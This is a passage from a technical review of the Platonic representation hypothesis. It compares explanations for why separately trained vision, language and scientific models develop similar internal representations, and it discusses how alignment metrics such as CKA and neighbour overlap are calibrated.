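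Ziyin and Chuang add irreversibility as a fourth cause. They see no difference in capacity, tasks or simplicity that could favour the aligned solutions in their linear networks, because all the best solutions compute the same function. Whether irreversibility is a separate cause depends on what "simplicity" means. The solutions are equally simple as functions, but the entropic term favours small activations and gradients, which Ziyin and Chuang themselves describe as a kind of simplicity. Huh and colleagues include implicit biases of training in their third cause, simplicity, so they could count the entropic term as one of its sources.

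The four causes still make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one thing:

| Cause | What to change | Expected effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Network size, with the same data and tasks | Rises with size |
| Many tasks | Number of tasks, at a fixed size | Rises with each task |
| Simplicity | Strength of weight decay or dropout | Rises until learning suffers |
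| Irreversibility | Learning rate, batch size and training time, with the function fixed | Rises as training erases more of the start |

Changing network size can't separate the effects of capacity and simplicity bias if the bias grows with size. A better test of capacity is whether small networks stay different even when strongly regularised.

The two accounts differ most clearly on weight decay. Huh and colleagues list it as a source of simplicity, which should make networks more alike, while Ziyin and Chuang list it among the things that spoil alignment. The small ReLU networks described earlier lost alignment at large weight decay, which tentatively favours Ziyin and Chuang. The networks described earlier whose CKA across seeds rose with the number of tasks support the second cause.

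Irreversibility alone does not predict the trend that motivated the hypothesis. In the linear theorem, every network wide enough for the task can align perfectly, so making such a network larger or more capable does not increase how well it can align.

### What a score of 0.16 could mean

A score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level but far below 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

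Suppose the 1,024 items fall into 16 topics of 64 items each, and each model's ten neighbours for an item are drawn at random from the other 63 items in its topic. The expected score is then 10/63, or 0.159, so agreement on 16 broad topics would be enough to produce the result. But two models with much more in common could score just as low if the captions left out most of what the images show.

Huh and colleagues treat alignment as something to explain, whereas Ziyin and colleagues treat perfect alignment as the default. Several known disturbances are present together when the comparison is between a language model and a vision model: the training targets differ, each type of input contains information the other lacks, and most such models use weight decay. The default view therefore doesn't predict a particular score, but it does predict that the score should rise towards 1 as the disturbances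 are removed.

Missing information is probably the easiest cause of imperfect alignment between language and vision models to reduce. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, gave language models longer and longer descriptions of the same photographs. Agreement with vision models rose at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. So terse captions explain part of the gap. The rest could come from the different training targets or from information that no description captures, or nonlinear networks may not align perfectly by default.

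### Scores that rise with width and depth

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wider layers get higher CKA scores even when they have nothing to do with each other. For two layers of width $d$ with independent random activations, equally variable in every direction, the linear CKA on $n$ inputs is about

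$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.2 for a width of 256 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. The effect is smaller for real activations, because they vary mostly in a few directions, but it still grows with width.

Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually report the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

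Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match their images. They recompute the highest score after each of many shuffles and set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, where $s$ is the raw score, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

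Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that score depends on the number of neighbours $k$ and the number of items $n$, not on width. Items had similar neighbours in both models, but the distances between them differed. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on shared neighbourhoods.

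A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one, and the 204 pairs are far from independent because they come from only eight model families. More importantly for Ziyin's account, perfect alignment requires all distances to match up to an overall scale, whereas the evidence that holds up best after calibration supports a weaker claim.

Language models also differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates linear CKA into the alignment between the average representations of each scene and a reliability factor for each type of input. Correcting for reliability changed the ranking of models and the apparent effect of size.

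### Broad categories and fine detail

When Koepke and colleagues kept $k$ at 10 and increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, the two models may find good but different matches. For example, the vision model might find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

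According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), at least part of this fall is due to scale, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of models with the same type of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. When Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to 1 per cent of the collection, the score for images and text stayed stable. Gröger and colleagues call ten neighbours local, but Koepke and colleagues regard them as a measure of coarse structure, because ten is about 1 per cent of the 1,024 items Gröger and colleagues used.

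The score still falls less than it would if the models agreed only on which of 16 topics each item belonged to, which would give about 0.00001 among 15 million items. A score of 0.008 corresponds to agreement on about 12,000 topics of equal size. That would suggest quite detailed agreement, but most of the matches that survived in the large collections were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed.

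Koepke and colleagues also compared the models on ImageNet photographs with long descriptions. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by the rank order of all the distances. The results differ because three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Six language models agreed closely on how to order the descriptions within a single class, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the fine detail is not noise. Models of each type share this detail, but vision models organise it differently from language models.

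This result is consistent with the theorem about linear networks, but it limits how far the theorem extends. The theorem covers invertible distortions of the inputs, which do not affect the hidden layer's representation, and no invertible map turns a photograph into its caption.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models still become more like vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 with those captions and 0.66 with detailed ones written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language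 model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference. Alignment did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical word problems. All these alignment scores again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they support the trend only for coarse agreement.

Herbst and colleagues report that, with better captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. This was higher than the score for the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained together to match pictures with captions. Two models with the same type of input scored about 0.5, so a realistic ceiling for images and text is probably nearer 0.5 than 1.

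### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns across 59 scientific models. Some take molecules written as strings of letters, some take the positions of atoms in space, and others take protein sequences or structures. On familiar kinds of material, models that predicted energy more accurately also had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model.

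Training data mattered more than design in this comparison. Models with the eSEN design had representations closer to those of a different design trained on the same dataset than to those of eSEN models trained on other data. On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, the models grouped by design instead. Almost all of them predicted poorly on these molecules and their representations contained nearly the same information, so high similarity can mean that all the models lack the same information.

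Accurate models did not always have similar representations either. MACE-OFF, for example, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations aligned only weakly with those of other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it is in a local optimum, which would be a case of lock-in, but the weak alignment may also be due to its training data, which differed from that of most of the other models.

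The trend with accuracy is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. The researchers compared the last hidden layer, just before the output, where models that predict the same energies well should encode much of the same information. Many of the 59 models are also closely related, including eleven versions of one design and eight of another.

### Similar representations without batch noise

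van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, explain why large networks of different designs might learn similar representations without using batch noise or finite steps. They divide a network into an encoder, which maps inputs to a hidden layer, and a decoder, which maps the hidden layer to outputs. Then they take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with targets $y_1$ and $y_2$, whose hidden representations start close together. Over such a short distance, each half of the network is approximately linear.

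Their main assumption is that a sufficiently flexible network adjusts these linear approximations by gradient flow, as if they were its weights. The design of the network then matters only through the speeds at which the two halves learn. If the speeds are equal, the squared distance between the two hidden representations ends at

$$D = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}, \qquad B = \lVert x_2 - x_1\rVert\,\lVert y_2 - y_1\rVert$$

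The number $A$ depends on the starting weights and the distance between the inputs. Unequal speeds rescale $B$ by a constant and change $A$ slightly.

This is the two-weight network again. If the inputs and the targets are each one unit apart, then $B = 1$ and $A$ is the conserved quantity $u^2 - v^2$. A starting imbalance of 3.99 gives $D = 4.23$, as in network A's first channel. $A$ usually dominates when the starting weights are large, and the hidden layer keeps its random initial arrangement, but when they are small, $B$ dominates and the data determine the distances.

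In experiments with two inputs, the theory fitted the learning curves of networks with various designs after van Rossem and Saxe fitted the two speeds for each one. On handwritten digits, they compared the theory's predictions with the measured distances between 100 images, averaged over 50 training runs. The correlation was 0.70, or 0.51 when they excluded pairs of images showing the same digit. The theory failed for a two-layer network on a small logic task, where the network was not flexible enough, and in the early layers of a 20-layer network. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory from pairs of inputs to whole datasets.

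Like the earlier example of small, nearly balanced starting weights, the theory is an alternative to the strong claim that universality requires irreversible training. It complements the weaker claim that irreversibility helps, because when the starting weights are large, $A$ persists under gradient flow and something else has to remove it.

The two accounts also predict different universal representations. In the linear example with stretched inputs, gradient flow from small weights leaves the hidden distances stretched by the square root of the input stretch, while the entropic term cancels the stretch. Training the same networks with small steps and then with large, noisy ones would show whether the hidden layer moves from the first prediction towards the second.

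### No gradient-flow control group

All the trained vision, language and scientific models in these comparisons learned in finite steps from random batches, so their training was irreversible to some degree. No one has measured how irreversible each run was. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether the models would be less alike without irreversibility.

Comparisons between models of different designs also provide little evidence about whether training erases the information in a model's starting weights. To test this, a researcher needs several runs of the same design from different seeds, because models of different designs have no common set of starting weights to vary.

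Shared data and methods alone could produce much of the similarity. Many of the models learned from overlapping parts of the internet, and most of the recent ones are transformers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware also make designs more alike. The test inputs matter too, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers it unlikely that the models and their capacity alone explain alignment. It also notes that there is no consensus on what representations are converging to.

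Slower training could serve as a control. A researcher could train a small language model and a small vision model from several seeds, once at an ordinary learning rate and once at a tenth of that rate for ten times as many steps, taking the same precautions as in the experiment proposed for image networks. The slower training would cut erasure by batch noise to about a tenth. If the scores between images and captions were the same at both speeds, erasure by batch noise would be an unlikely explanation for the similarity.
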